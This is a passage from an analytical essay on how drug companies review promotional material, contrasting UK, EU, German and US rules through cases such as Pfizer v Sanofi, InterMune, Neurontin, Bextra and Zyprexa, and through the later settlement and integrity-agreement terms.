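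Article 98 doesn't require anyone to sign each piece of promotional material. It also doesn't specify where the scientific service belongs in the company, so the wording alone would not prevent a company from putting the service under the head of marketing.

EFPIA's code also requires each member company to have a named professional approve promotional material before release. This person must be a doctor or, where appropriate, a pharmacist in the company's scientific service, and must certify the material's final form in much the same terms as a UK signatory. The company must make a senior employee responsible for supervising compliance with the code. But companies can organise the scientific service to suit their resources, and the approval rule does not require the doctor to be outside the commercial chain.

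Germany goes further on personal responsibility. Under section 74a of its Medicines Act (*Arzneimittelgesetz*), a company that markets medicines must appoint an information officer with the necessary expertise and reliability, and must name that person to the authorities in advance. The officer is responsible for scientific information about the medicines, and in particular for ensuring that the packaging, patient leaflet, information for doctors and advertising agree with the marketing authorisation.

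Section 74a does not require the officer to certify each item. In a large company one person could hardly read everything, so the officer must delegate and rely on a good procedure. A UK certificate shows who approved a leaflet, whereas a German officer has a broader duty that applies whether or not they saw the leaflet.

The officer can also be personally liable. Under Germany's law on advertising medicines (*Heilmittelwerbegesetz*), deliberately misleading advertising is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison, and negligently misleading advertising can lead to a fine. The authorities would have to show that the officer was personally at fault, not just that he or she held the post. In practice, competitors' civil suits over German drug advertising are more common than prosecutions.

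Even a small risk of prosecution gives the officer a good reason to offer an impatient brand manager for refusing material. It may also lead some officers to refuse useful material to protect themselves. The company still chooses the officer, and section 74a does not require the officer's manager to be independent of sales.

### The American committee's decision rule

In the US, each company decides how its review committee reaches a decision, unless a settlement with the government restricts its choice. A company could require unanimity, which gives every reviewer a veto, let the regulatory reviewer decide, as in the model Whittlesey describes, or treat all the reviewers as advisers to the head of the business unit. If a reviewer objected to the heart-tablet headline, the company would have to drop it under the first rule but could still print it under the last.

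A committee that needs unanimity is stricter than the UK code in one respect, because a lawyer can block a piece that the doctor likes. Its weakness is that its members share responsibility. The medical reviewer may assume that the regulatory reviewer has checked the comparison with a rival drug, while the regulatory reviewer assumes the medical reviewer has. A UK signatory certifies the whole piece, so they cannot easily claim that part of it was a colleague's job.

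### Pfizer v Sanofi

A recent UK case involved two ways of protecting babies from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a lung infection that can be fatal in infants. The UK's national programme uses a Pfizer vaccine given to pregnant women, while Ireland's uses nirsevimab, a Sanofi antibody given to babies.

On 13 February 2025 the *Health Service Journal*, a trade publication for the British health sector, ran an article funded by Sanofi and written by one of its senior leaders, whom Pfizer identified as Sanofi's UK general manager. The article reported a 94% fall in RSV hospitalisations in Ireland, then described UK admission rates as "roughly the same" as the previous winter's, "which I believe is worrying".

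As PMCPA's *CASE/0689/08/25 Pfizer v Sanofi* (2026) explains, the comparison was misleading. The Irish figure was for babies under one, whose hospitalisations had fallen from 413 to 24, while the UK figure was for all children under five. Clinics began vaccinating women from the 28th week of pregnancy in August 2024 in Scotland and in September in England. A woman vaccinated at 28 weeks on 1 September would have been due in late November. Nearly all the children in the UK figure had therefore been born before the vaccine could have protected them, so the rate could not have fallen by much however well the vaccine worked.

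Sanofi had regulatory reviewers examine the article, and a medical signatory approved it on 7 February as non-promotional. The "material owner", the employee responsible for the item, then uploaded the final version with the journal's banner and other web elements and approved it personally, although Sanofi's own procedure required a signatory to give that approval. The PMCPA ruled that the article was promotional even though it named neither product, because readers were invited to compare the two countries' programmes. Sanofi had therefore breached Clause 8.1, because the final form had no certificate.

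Sanofi breached the clause again on LinkedIn, where the article's author posted a link to it and a colleague shared the post, adding "Some excellent questions raised". The PMCPA treats such posts as separate items that need their own certificates, although Sanofi had argued that sharing the article was acceptable because it had approved the article for the public. According to Pfizer, the colleague was Sanofi's medical lead. If so, the medical department cannot always be relied on to restrain the commercial one.

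The missing certificate is the clearest breach, but it probably isn't why readers were misled. The late additions Sanofi described were a banner and web elements, so the bad comparison was apparently already in the text when the medical signatory approved it. If a signatory had also certified the final version, Sanofi would have avoided the first breach of Clause 8.1, but the *Health Service Journal* would have carried the same article.

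Something similar happened with another item in the case. In January 2025 a *Sunday Express* journalist sent Sanofi five questions about RSV. The company had its answers certified, although the code required only an examination, so the PMCPA found no fault with the approval process. It still ruled that the answers were misleading, disparaged Pfizer's vaccine and promoted a prescription medicine to the public. In one answer, Sanofi emphasised that the peak weekly admission rate for under-fives was higher than in the previous winter. The rate had risen from 41.5 to 42.24 per 100,000, an increase of less than 2%.

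Signatories approved the same faulty comparison in two pieces, though spotting the fault required little more than counting months. The PMCPA did not rule on who managed the signatories, so the case does not show whether commercial pressure affected their judgement. A signatory would find it awkward to tell a general manager that an article under the manager's own name was misleading, especially if the signatory's boss reported to that manager.

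The PMCPA found three breaches of Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, and reported Sanofi to its Appeal Board. In May 2026 the board decided to reprimand the company publicly. The PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Sanofi* refers to "a complete absence of appropriate compliance checks and balances". That seems too strong, since Sanofi had checks and they failed. The company accepted that there had been problems with its culture, compliance and governance, but told the board that these were limited to one business unit and that most of the leaders involved had since changed.

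The board considered ordering a PMCPA audit, but instead told Sanofi to bring the results of a third-party audit to a hearing on 15 October 2026, and postponed its decision on further sanctions until then. The PMCPA published its interim report and the reprimand in July, seventeen months after the article appeared, and its *Clause 8* page still listed the case as interim that autumn. The reprimand names Sanofi but none of the company's signatories.

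## How commercial interests defeated review: four cases

Sanofi's signatories saw the misleading article before publication and approved it. In the four American cases below, people who wanted sales got around review or used the medical staff who might have objected. The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. A jury convicted InterMune's chief executive after a seven-week trial, while the other three cases ended in guilty pleas, which establish what the defendants admitted but not everything prosecutors said they could have proved.

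### InterMune: a press release the scientists never saw

The drug Actimmune was the main source of revenue for InterMune, a Californian biotechnology company. The FDA had approved it for two rare childhood diseases, but most sales were for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a fatal scarring of the lungs that had no approved treatment. Each IPF patient would pay about $50,000 a year. In July 2001 W. Scott Harkonen, a doctor and InterMune's chief executive, told a national sales meeting that this market was worth $2.5 billion and that he saw no reason not to capture 40% of it. The figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), which summarises the trial record for the Supreme Court.

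InterMune was then testing Actimmune against a placebo in IPF patients. Before anyone could see who had received the drug, the company set one main aim, which was for patients to live without their lungs getting worse. It also ranked ten secondary aims by clinical importance. Survival was seventh, partly because of concern that too few patients would die for a reliable analysis.

The drug missed the main aim and all ten secondary ones. The figures improved as InterMune went on looking:

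| Analysis | Planned in advance? | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without worsening of the lungs | Yes, main aim | No significant difference | 0.52 |
| Survival, all patients | Yes, seventh secondary aim | 40% fewer deaths | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with relatively good lung function | No | Fewer deaths | 0.024 |
| Survival, mild and moderate disease | No | 70% fewer deaths | 0.004 |

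Michael Crager, the chief biostatistician, requested the first unplanned analysis, a normal way to find ideas for another trial. Harkonen then ordered two more. One split the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using boundaries InterMune chose, and the other merged the mild and moderate groups. In the merged group, 6 of 126 patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 21 of 128 on placebo. According to trial testimony, Harkonen had said they would have Crager "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they wanted.

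Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician who chaired the outside committee monitoring the trial, compared this to judging a marksman. One hit on the target means little until you know how many shots he took. If a drug does nothing, a single test still has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. With eleven unrelated tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The aims of a real trial overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Analyses devised after seeing the data add more tests, and readers have no way to count them. Outside the merged group, patients with severe disease died more often on Actimmune than on placebo.

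Several people warned Harkonen about these problems. Fleming told him that the trial had produced no evidence of a meaningful benefit. Steven Porter, the chief medical officer, said it was impossible to know whether the survival findings were real, and an FDA official said something similar. Harkonen had Fleming disinvited from a later call with the FDA, and sent the agency only some of the unplanned analyses.

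InterMune issued its press release on 28 August 2002 under the headline "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". In the line below, the company claimed a 70% reduction in mortality in mild to moderate disease. It acknowledged in the text that the trial had missed its main aim, but did not mention the ten missed secondary aims or that the 70% came from an analysis devised after the results were in.

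Clinical staff would normally have reviewed such a release, but nobody with a clinical or statistical background saw a complete draft of this one. Harkonen misled the company's general counsel into believing that clinical and regulatory staff had checked it. Some of those staff had asked to see it, according to the federal appeal court's opinion, *United States v. W. Harkonen* (Ninth Circuit, 2013). Harkonen berated the head of an outside communications firm for letting the vice president of regulatory affairs see a draft.

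Fleming was "stunned" when he read the published version, and wrote to the company to complain. Harkonen apologised to the chair of the trial's steering committee and promised to correct the record. InterMune issued a second release but never retracted the first, which its sales representatives kept using.

InterMune settled in 2006, agreeing to pay more than $36.9 million and entering a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a criminal charge while the company cooperates and reforms (U.S. Department of Justice, *Biopharmaceutical Firm Intermune to Pay U.S. Over $36 Million*, 2006). In September 2009 a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and acquitted him of misbranding. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation with six months of home confinement, a $20,000 fine and 200 hours of community service (U.S. Department of Justice,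 *Former InterMune CEO Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements*). The government also excluded him from federal health programmes for five years (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case*, 2013).

President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The White House (2021) attributed the conviction to "a misleading caption in a press release", which understates the evidence against him.

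Putting InterMune's reviewers outside the commercial chain would probably not have helped much. Crager and Porter seem to have been independent-minded already, since they told the chief executive, Harkonen, what he did not want to hear. Fleming did not even work for the company. But none of them could stop a release they had not seen. A rule that nothing goes out without a named scientist's approval would have been more useful, provided that the general counsel confirmed the approval with the scientist instead of taking Harkonen's word for it. Even that might not have been enough, because everyone at InterMune ultimately answered to Harkonen.

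### Was the press release a scientific opinion?

PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, thought the conviction set a dangerous precedent. Its *Brief of Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America as Amicus Curiae* (2011), filed in support of Harkonen's appeal, argued that prosecutors had turned a disagreement about data into a crime. The press release printed the p-values and drew a conclusion from them, without inventing patients or altering measurements. PhRMA argued that the constitutional protection of free speech should rule out a fraud conviction over a scientific claim if at least one reasonable expert could believe it. Otherwise, it said, companies would be afraid to discuss uncertain findings, including some that might help patients.

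PhRMA also accused the government of contradicting its own argument in *Matrixx*, a Supreme Court case about what a drug company must tell its investors. The government had argued there that evidence of a side effect can matter even if its p-value is slightly above 0.05, and that the same is true of evidence of benefit. Actimmune's p-value for survival among all patients was 0.084. PhRMA thought it absurd to prosecute someone over the difference between data "demonstrating" a benefit and data "suggesting" one.

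The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2013. It agreed that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent", but the jury had found that Harkonen intended to deceive, so this was not a genuine debate. A misleading statement can be fraudulent even if it is not literally false. The judges also distinguished doing an analysis from describing it. InterMune's former senior director of biostatistics had testified that unplanned analyses are good science when they generate ideas for future studies, but that he "winced" at the release because it overstated how conclusive the results were.

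Harkonen hid the release from the colleagues best able to argue with him, so it is hard to see it as an open contribution to a debate. The trial judge called his efforts to keep people from reviewing it "powerful circumstantial evidence" of intent to defraud. Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) argues that scientists should not worry too much about the ruling, since the jury had to find a specific intent to deceive and not just a mistaken interpretation.

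PhRMA's argument about disclosure is also weaker than it looks. A p-value of 0.004 is impressive if it comes from the only analysis a company ran, but much less so if it comes from the third attempt to divide up a failed trial. Printing the number without disclosing the earlier analyses gives readers false confidence. PhRMA's brief describes 0.084 as a 91.6% likelihood that the association "would not have occurred randomly". Readers could take this to mean that the drug had a 91.6% chance of working, which a p-value does not measure.

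Still, no court fully tested the scientific defence. Harkonen called no medical or statistical expert at trial to dispute the prosecution's witnesses. At sentencing he submitted declarations from prominent biostatisticians at Harvard and Stanford, and his lawyer told Scrip, a trade publication, that leading scientists had sworn that the release was not false or misleading. The appeal court refused to use evidence the jury had never considered to overturn the verdict. The Justice Department maintained that the declarations at most supported a survival benefit as a reasonable inference, whereas the release had presented it as proven.

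The ruling also has limited reach. The Ninth Circuit did not publish it as a precedent. Because the court found the release misleading, it did not need to address a 2012 decision in which another appeal court protected truthful off-label promotion, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Harkonen Decision Does Not Undermine Recent Second Circuit Precedent*.

### Neurontin: medical staff who sold

Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, sold the epilepsy drug Neurontin. In December 1993 the FDA approved it for adults who were already taking another anti-seizure medicine. Parke-Davis also promoted it for pain and bipolar disorder, as the only drug for epilepsy ("monotherapy"), and at doses above the recommended range. Off-label uses grew from about 15% of all uses in 1994 to 94% in 2002.

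In 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two felony counts, for distributing Neurontin without adequate directions for its intended uses and for distributing an unapproved new drug. Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States*, which gives the prosecution's account but quotes many internal plans and recorded messages. Prosecutors also accused the company of making false and misleading statements about the drug. They did not charge the company over those statements, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was liable for them.

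The company introduced medical liaisons in late 1995. They were supposed to be neutral scientific experts, and doctors who would not see a sales representative often agreed to see them. Parke-Davis's position was that a liaison could discuss off-label uses if the doctor raised the subject first. In practice, staff made sure that the subject came up. One liaison explained the routine in a recorded message that a regional business director sent to the whole Northeast:

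1. The sales representative steers the doctor towards wanting to know more about, say, Neurontin for pain.
2. The representative offers to bring in "a researcher" from medical affairs.
3. The liaison presents the data.
4. The representative sums up and asks for the business, because, as the liaison put it, "this is something we can't do".

Some liaisons also misrepresented themselves. David Franklin, who later brought a whistleblower suit, had a doctorate in biochemistry and no clinical experience. According to prosecutors, the company taught him to pose as a neurology specialist researching epilepsy. Former employees said they had been told that the body excreted anything above 3,600 mg a day without further benefit. Liaisons had instructions not to mention this, since higher doses meant higher sales.

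In March 1996 a doctor elsewhere in Parke-Davis wrote an accurate reply to a practitioner in North Carolina, saying that the company had not investigated Neurontin for nerve pain and that the writer knew of no controlled data on how well it worked. Doctors who accepted a liaison's visit instead of writing to the company might hear the opposite.

Management knew that sales representatives were promoting off-label uses. Annual marketing plans listed growth in "emerging uses" as a goal and budgeted for it. In October 1995 a memorandum to the vice president of marketing and others reported how often representatives gave doctors off-label messages. Outside data showed that an off-label use was the main message in 30–50% of sales visits. Prosecutors found no evidence that the company had disciplined anyone for off-label promotion before their investigation began.

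Senior managers had also decided not to seek approval for most of these uses. In May 1997 they overruled marketing executives who wanted to seek it for some types of pain. Neurontin's patent was running out, and broader approval would have let cheap generic copies compete with pregabalin, a similar drug the company was developing. Prosecutors accepted that a company may choose not to seek approval for a use, but promoting the drug for that use anyway was a crime.

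Prosecutors and the company agreed that the illegal promotion had earned about $150 million. The calculation used a profit of $80 per prescription, which implies almost 1.9 million prescriptions, or roughly a third of all new Neurontin prescriptions from mid-1995 to early 1999. The company paid $430 million plus interest, including a $240 million fine. But the $150 million estimate stops in 1999, and off-label use continued to grow afterward.

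It is much less clear what internal review did. The memorandum does not describe a review committee, but it mentions "official company-approved slides and agendas". After the FDA rejected monotherapy in August 1997, the company removed that word from the titles of talks and slides, but speakers still covered the same subject. The internal agenda for a meeting in Aspen the previous year listed a talk on migraine that was missing from the official programme. So somebody was approving documents, but the approved titles did not match what doctors heard.

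Of the four cases, Neurontin gives the most reason to doubt that reporting lines keep medical staff independent. The liaisons already belonged to the medical department, and their managers were supposed to report to its head. In practice, the liaisons worked closely with regional business directors and had little supervision from headquarters. Their own medical managers also pushed sales. The associate medical director for the Northeast left them a message saying "we want to sell Neurontin on pain".

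Real separation would have required someone outside sales to set the liaisons' goals, choose which doctors they visited and judge their performance. That would probably have reduced the selling, but it would not have stopped the sales representatives, whom Parke-Davis threatened with probation and dismissal if they missed their prescription targets. A committee also could not have reviewed every conversation. The company paid doctors to let representatives sit in on appointments, and one representative reported afterwards that he had influenced two prescriptions that day.

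### Bextra: material the sales force wrote itself

The FDA approved Pfizer's painkiller Bextra in November 2001 for arthritis and menstrual pain, but refused to approve it for pain around surgery. One of its concerns was a study in which patients who took the drug after heart bypass surgery had more heart and circulation problems. Mary Holloway, a regional manager who oversaw about 100 sales representatives and district managers, received a copy of the FDA's letter in December 2001. She asked other managers not to share it with the representatives.

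Holloway pleaded guilty in 2009 to distributing a misbranded drug, a misdemeanour. The FDA's *Proposal to Debar*, a letter proposing to bar her from working for drug companies for five years, sets out the facts behind her conviction. (Pfizer appears in it as "Pharmco".) Her team promoted Bextra for surgical pain and at unapproved doses. It also drafted and distributed protocols, "pain management pathways" and standing orders. Such documents can be more valuable than a leaflet, because if a hospital adopts a standing order, its staff may give the drug to every patient who has a certain operation, without a doctor deciding each time.

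Holloway also had her representatives claim that Bextra carried no cardiovascular risks and was safer than Vioxx, a rival painkiller, though no study comparing the two had shown this. In April 2002 she emailed instructions to promote Bextra to surgeons as a way to reduce dangerous blood clots in the legs, though she knew of no study that supported the claim. Pfizer withdrew the drug in April 2005.

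Prosecutors also alleged that Holloway told representatives to have medical letters sent to doctors who preferred Vioxx, as if those doctors had asked Pfizer a question, according to CBS News' *Document Shows Rogue Bextra Operation Inside Pfizer*. A company may answer a doctor's question about an off-label use, but the answer becomes an advertisement if the company only pretends that the doctor asked.

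The FDA's letter shows what the sales team wrote and handed out, but not whether Pfizer's reviewers had seen any of it. Holloway said the company approved. Her lawyer told the sentencing judge that she had developed the blood-clot message responsibly, after consulting prominent clinicians, and that staff collected and shared protocols across Pfizer's sales regions as "part of the Pfizer culture". In April 2002, the lawyer wrote, two superiors complimented Holloway on a presentation at which she gave a Pfizer consultant a $100,000 research grant. A Pfizer medical director who was there wrote to another that Holloway "was awesome" (CBS News' *Pfizer Exec*).

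Holloway was asking for a lighter sentence, which gave her a reason to spread the blame, and praise for a presentation does not amount to approval of a standing order. But it would be surprising if one region had done all this alone. Pfizer's subsidiary Pharmacia & Upjohn agreed to plead guilty to a felony, misbranding Bextra with intent to defraud or mislead. The plea was part of a $2.3 billion settlement over several products, which the U.S. Department of Justice described as its largest health care fraud settlement. Holloway received a $75,000 fine and two years' probation (Fierce Biotech's *Pharmaceutical Company Manager Sentenced for Off-Label Marketing*). Another Pfizer sales manager received six months of home confinement and three years' probation for obstructing the investigation rather than for promoting the drug (Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Sales Manager Gets Probation for Deleting Bextra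 Off-Label Data*).

Moving Pfizer's reviewers out of the commercial chain would have done little to stop a representative from typing up a protocol and giving it to a surgeon, because staff can bypass even an independent review. To catch this kind of promotion, someone has to check what representatives send and say, for instance by reading their emails or asking doctors. If Holloway's account is accurate, a medical director saw her present and was delighted, so the observer also has to be willing to object.

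Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, was already under an integrity agreement when the Neurontin settlement expanded that agreement in 2004. The promotion covered by Holloway's conviction continued after that, until April 2005.

### Zyprexa: a campaign aimed outside the label

The FDA approved Eli Lilly's antipsychotic Zyprexa for psychotic disorders and, in March 2000, for acute mania in bipolar disorder. In January 2009 Lilly agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour, admitting that between September 1999 and 31 March 2001 it had promoted Zyprexa to treat dementia, including Alzheimer's disease, in elderly people. It agreed to a penalty of $615 million and to pay up to $800 million to settle civil claims by federal and state health programmes.

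According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Memorandum for Entry of Plea and Sentencing*, the promotion lasted until at least November 2003 and also covered depression, aggression and sleep problems. Lilly did not admit that the promotion had continued past March 2001. Lilly's earlier convictions over two other drugs allowed prosecutors to charge a felony, but they chose not to.

Prosecutors said that Lilly's managers had planned the campaign for Zyprexa. The company was about to lose its patent on the antidepressant Prozac. In 1999 it sent a sales force into nursing homes, although schizophrenia, which Zyprexa was approved to treat, is rare among the elderly. Representatives sold the drug for sleep and behaviour problems with the slogan "5 at 5", meaning five milligrams at five in the afternoon. They also presented weight gain, a known side effect, as a benefit for elderly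 patients, despite a written caution from the FDA.

In October 2000 Lilly extended the campaign to family doctors, who had almost no approved use for Zyprexa. It trained representatives to talk about symptoms instead of diagnoses, and to begin with a profile of an invented patient, Martha, who had dementia with agitation. In March 2001 a manager from the drug's brand team told these representatives that $100 million in extra sales was "a must-have".

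In October 2008, Lilly settled separate consumer-protection claims by the attorneys general of more than thirty states, who alleged that it had marketed Zyprexa for off-label uses and had not adequately told doctors about the drug's side effects. The settlement also covered medical information, such as letters answering doctors' questions, and gave medical staff rather than marketers the final say over what those letters contained. This term suggests that the states worried about marketers' influence over the letters, but it does not prove that marketers had been writing them.

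Independent reviewers might have made more difference here than in the other three cases, because Lilly's campaign depended on patient profiles and training materials, which a committee can read in advance. Any reviewer who compared the Martha profile with Zyprexa's label should have rejected it. Either no reviewer saw the profile, a reviewer approved it, or a reviewer objected and was overruled. A reviewer whose bonus did not depend on Zyprexa sales would have found it easier to refuse.

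Other parts of the campaign would have been harder to catch by reading the promotional material alone. Agitation also occurs in mania, so a page about treating agitation can look consistent with the label until the reviewer learns that representatives are taking it to nursing homes. To learn that, the reviewer would have needed to see the marketing plan. An appeal would probably have gone to senior executives at Lilly, where a product team heard at a July 2001 meeting that the company was "betting the farm" on Zyprexa.

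## What settlements required companies to separate

Settlements in cases like these often govern how the company behaves afterwards. State attorneys general use consent judgments, which are settlements that a court enters as an order. The federal government uses corporate integrity agreements, which are contracts between a company and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG). The company accepts compliance duties, usually for five years, and in return the inspector general does not seek to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes, whose business few drug companies could afford to lose.

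Four settlements, two with states and two with the federal government, required companies to remove sales and marketing staff from several tasks, such as awarding education grants. They did much less to separate those staff from the review of promotional material.

### Lilly: who writes the medical letters

Lilly settled with the states over Zyprexa in October 2008, paying $62 million and denying wrongdoing. Arizona's copy of the settlement, the Attorney General's *Consent Judgment*, gave Lilly's medical staff "ultimate responsibility" for developing and approving the medical content of letters that answered doctors' questions. Regulatory and legal staff could add their own approvals. Sales and marketing staff could suggest topics but not develop the content, and sales representatives could not hand out the letters.

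If a doctor asked a Lilly representative whether Zyprexa helped patients with dementia, the representative could mention that published studies existed or that researchers were looking into the question, and could offer to request a letter. The representative could not describe the studies or give an opinion of them. Only medical staff could reply in writing, and they had to tell the doctor that the use was off-label.

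These rules would have disrupted the routine that Parke-Davis's representatives and medical liaisons used to sell Neurontin. But the judgment defined "Lilly Medical" as the people assigned to the company's US medical organisation, and did not cover who managed them or how Lilly set their bonuses. The Parke-Davis liaisons also belonged to a medical department, and they still helped sell the drug. A Lilly doctor who promoted an off-label use in a reply would have breached a court order, but the order could be enforced only if someone noticed the breach.

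Letting marketers suggest topics for medical letters seems reasonable, since they hear what doctors are asking, but it also gives them some influence, because they can ask for letters on the uses that would sell best. The judgment limited that influence by defining a medical letter as a response to a question that Lilly had not prompted.

Lilly also had to leave the selecting and sending of journal articles about off-label uses to its medical staff. But if there was a "clinical necessity" in extraordinary circumstances, the president of Lilly USA could let other staff distribute a particular article. The president was an odd choice, because the head of a national business presumably answers for its sales. The real safeguard was that Lilly had to give every signing attorney general 30 business days' notice, and a state that objected could go to court.

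The rules for grants were stricter. Drug companies help fund continuing medical education, the courses that keep doctors' knowledge current, and a company could use this money to reward doctors who prescribe its drugs. Under the judgment, only the Lilly Grant Office could make decisions on Zyprexa grants. Sales and marketing staff could not start an application for a doctor, help choose speakers, or track whether grant recipients later prescribed more. The ban on tracking is clever because marketers have less reason to interfere with a grant if they cannot measure its effect on prescribing.

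Most of these terms lasted six years, and they covered only Zyprexa. The judgment restricted what advertisements could contain but had no clause on who should review them. For example, if Lilly built a patient profile around selected symptoms, it had to state the approved use clearly on the same page or the facing one. The profile of Martha, the invented patient with dementia, would have needed "schizophrenia and bipolar mania" printed beside it, showing that Zyprexa was not approved for her condition. The judgment also barred Lilly from using statistics after the fact to find and cite results that a study did not soundly support, as Harkonen had done at InterMune.

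### Pfizer and the states: television goes to the FDA first

Pfizer settled with 33 states in the same month over Bextra and a related painkiller, Celebrex. It paid $60 million and also denied wrongdoing. The Kansas Attorney General's *Journal Entry of Consent Judgment* (2008) contains almost the same rule on education grants, except that Pfizer's chief financial officer could still refuse to fund a grant the office had approved. The judgment also regulated what Pfizer sent out. For example, if Pfizer sent an article whose conclusion another sound study had called into question, it had to enclose a publication that reached a different conclusion. But the judgment did not reserve the writing of medical letters for medical staff.

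Some clauses closely match what Pfizer's sales force had done with Bextra. They barred Pfizer from trying to get a drug into a hospital's protocols or standing orders for an unapproved use, and from giving representatives prizes for "specifically increasing" off-label use. The word "specifically" leaves a large gap, because an ordinary bonus on total sales also rewards off-label prescriptions.

For seven years, Pfizer also had to send every new television campaign for consumers to the FDA and wait at least 45 days before running it. It had to change the campaign to follow any written comments, even if they arrived later. For a newly approved painkiller, the head of the FDA's drug centre could recommend that Pfizer delay all television advertising for up to 18 months.

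This is the only one of the four settlements that required a company to send advertisements to an outside reviewer before the public saw them. If the FDA did not give a substantive response within 45 days, Pfizer could run the campaign as long as it told the states. The requirement was therefore weaker than the Washington Attorney General's press release, *Pfizer accused of deceptively marketing products despite known health risks*, suggests when it says Pfizer had to "seek FDA approval". According to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Finalizes $60M Settlement With States Over Off-Label Marketing of COX-2 Inhibitors*, Pfizer said that its policy was already to send its television advertisements to the FDA. The judgment may therefore have changed little at first, but it did stop Pfizer from dropping that policy.

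Leaflets, emails and sales aids stayed with Pfizer's own reviewers, and the judgment had no clause on who those reviewers should be.

### Pfizer's federal agreement of 2009

Ten months later, Pfizer signed a *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with HHS-OIG as part of its $2.3 billion federal settlement. This agreement did cover internal review. It required policies under which committees of "appropriate qualified personnel (such as regulatory, medical, and/or legal personnel)" reviewed promotional material before Pfizer used it. Any significant departure from the usual procedure had to go to the compliance department.

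The agreement calls these groups the "Review Committees of the BUs", meaning Pfizer's business units. The clause did not prevent sales executives from managing the reviewers, but the name does not prove that they did, because a committee can serve a business unit without reporting to its president.

The agreement was much more specific about the chief compliance officer, who runs the company's programme for following the law. The officer had to belong to senior management, report directly to the chief executive, and report at least quarterly to the board's audit committee. The officer could not be the general counsel or chief financial officer, or be subordinate to either, probably because the general counsel has to defend the company and the chief financial officer has to worry about its results, so both might prefer that a problem not come out.

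Pfizer also had to watch for promotion that never reached a committee:

- Lawyers or compliance staff had to spend at least 60 full days a year accompanying representatives on their visits to doctors.
- Pfizer had to audit 200 promotional talks a year.
- Representatives had to pass questions about off-label uses to the medical information department, and the doctor had to sign each request. When Pfizer sent an answer, it also had to ask the doctor to get in touch if he or she had never asked the question.
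- At least once a year, Pfizer had to check which kinds of doctor each drug's representatives were visiting.

These measures address the problems in the earlier cases better than any change to the committee would have. The signature rule makes it harder for a representative to invent a doctor's question, as prosecutors said Holloway's team did with Bextra. A yearly review of the visiting lists might have caught the promotion of Zyprexa in nursing homes. However, sixty days of observation is a very small sample for a national sales force, and representatives will presumably behave well when a lawyer is riding with them.

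### QOL Medical: the recent form

QOL Medical is a small company that sells Sucraid, an enzyme for people with congenital sucrase-isomaltase deficiency (CSID), a rare inherited condition that keeps the body from properly digesting sugar. In November 2024 the company and its chief executive, Frederick Cooper, settled allegations of false claims for $47 million. Prosecutors had accused QOL of trying to expand Sucraid's use to off-label conditions such as irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), which is far more common.

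HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with QOL and Cooper lasts five years. As at Pfizer, the compliance officer reports to the chief executive and cannot be, or be subordinate to, the general counsel or the chief financial officer. The officer also cannot act as a lawyer for the company or supervise its lawyers, and may go to the board at any time. That access is important at QOL because the chief executive was a party to the settlement.

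QOL's board must include members who are neither employees nor executives. Each year, every member must approve a resolution stating that the board has made "a reasonable inquiry" and concluded that the compliance programme is effective. If the board cannot do so, it must explain why to the inspector general. Senior managers, including the vice president of marketing and the national sales director, must also certify each year that their own departments comply. QOL must hire an outside "independent review organization" to examine its systems and a selection of its transactions. This organisation must certify its independence and list its other work for QOL, but QOL chooses it. It checks the company's process and does not approve each leaflet before publication.

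QOL's clause on reviewing promotional material is nearly the same as Pfizer's from fifteen years earlier. It requires a policy under which "appropriate qualified personnel", again "such as regulatory, medical, and/or legal personnel", review the material, and their concerns are addressed and "elevated when appropriate". Read literally, the requirement is loose, because "such as" makes the three professions examples and "and/or" suggests that one of them might be enough. The clause does not specify who hears an elevated concern, or bar a brand manager from sitting on the committee, voting, or deciding the appeal.

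The same agreement requires that sales and marketing staff have "no involvement in, or influence over" the approval of grants. It also requires the people who monitor sales visits and promotional talks to be independent of the area they monitor. HHS-OIG had suitable wording and used it for these other tasks, so its omission here was probably not accidental.

There are decent reasons for treating review differently. A marketer has to be there to explain what a piece is for and to negotiate with the reviewers, and a company as small as QOL may have few people who understand the product. The agreement could have met these needs by letting marketers attend without a vote.

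QOL must have a policy on the pay of everyone engaged in "promotional functions", which the agreement defines to include the review and approval of promotional material. On paper, the policy has to cover reviewers' salaries and bonuses as well as sales representatives'. Pfizer's clause on pay applied only to sales representatives, but it required Pfizer to try to exclude off-label sales when calculating their bonuses. QOL's clause requires only that the policy address pay, so a policy that tied a reviewer's bonus to Sucraid sales would apparently satisfy it.

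| | Lilly and the states, 2008 | Pfizer and the states, 2008 | Pfizer, federal, 2009 | QOL, federal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about off-label uses | Medical staff write them | Rules on content only | Representatives pass questions to medical information | Policy required |
| Education grants | Grant office alone decides | Grant office decides, finance chief may refuse the money | Courses must be independent of Pfizer's control | No sales or marketing involvement |
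| Review of promotional material | No clause on reviewers | New television campaigns go to the FDA first | "Qualified personnel" on business units' committees | "Qualified personnel" |
| Monitoring of sales visits | No clause | No clause | Lawyers or compliance staff | Staff independent of the area |
| Pay | No clause | No prizes specifically for off-label use | Representatives' bonuses should exclude off-label sales | Policy required, covering reviewers too |

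### Asking companies to police themselves

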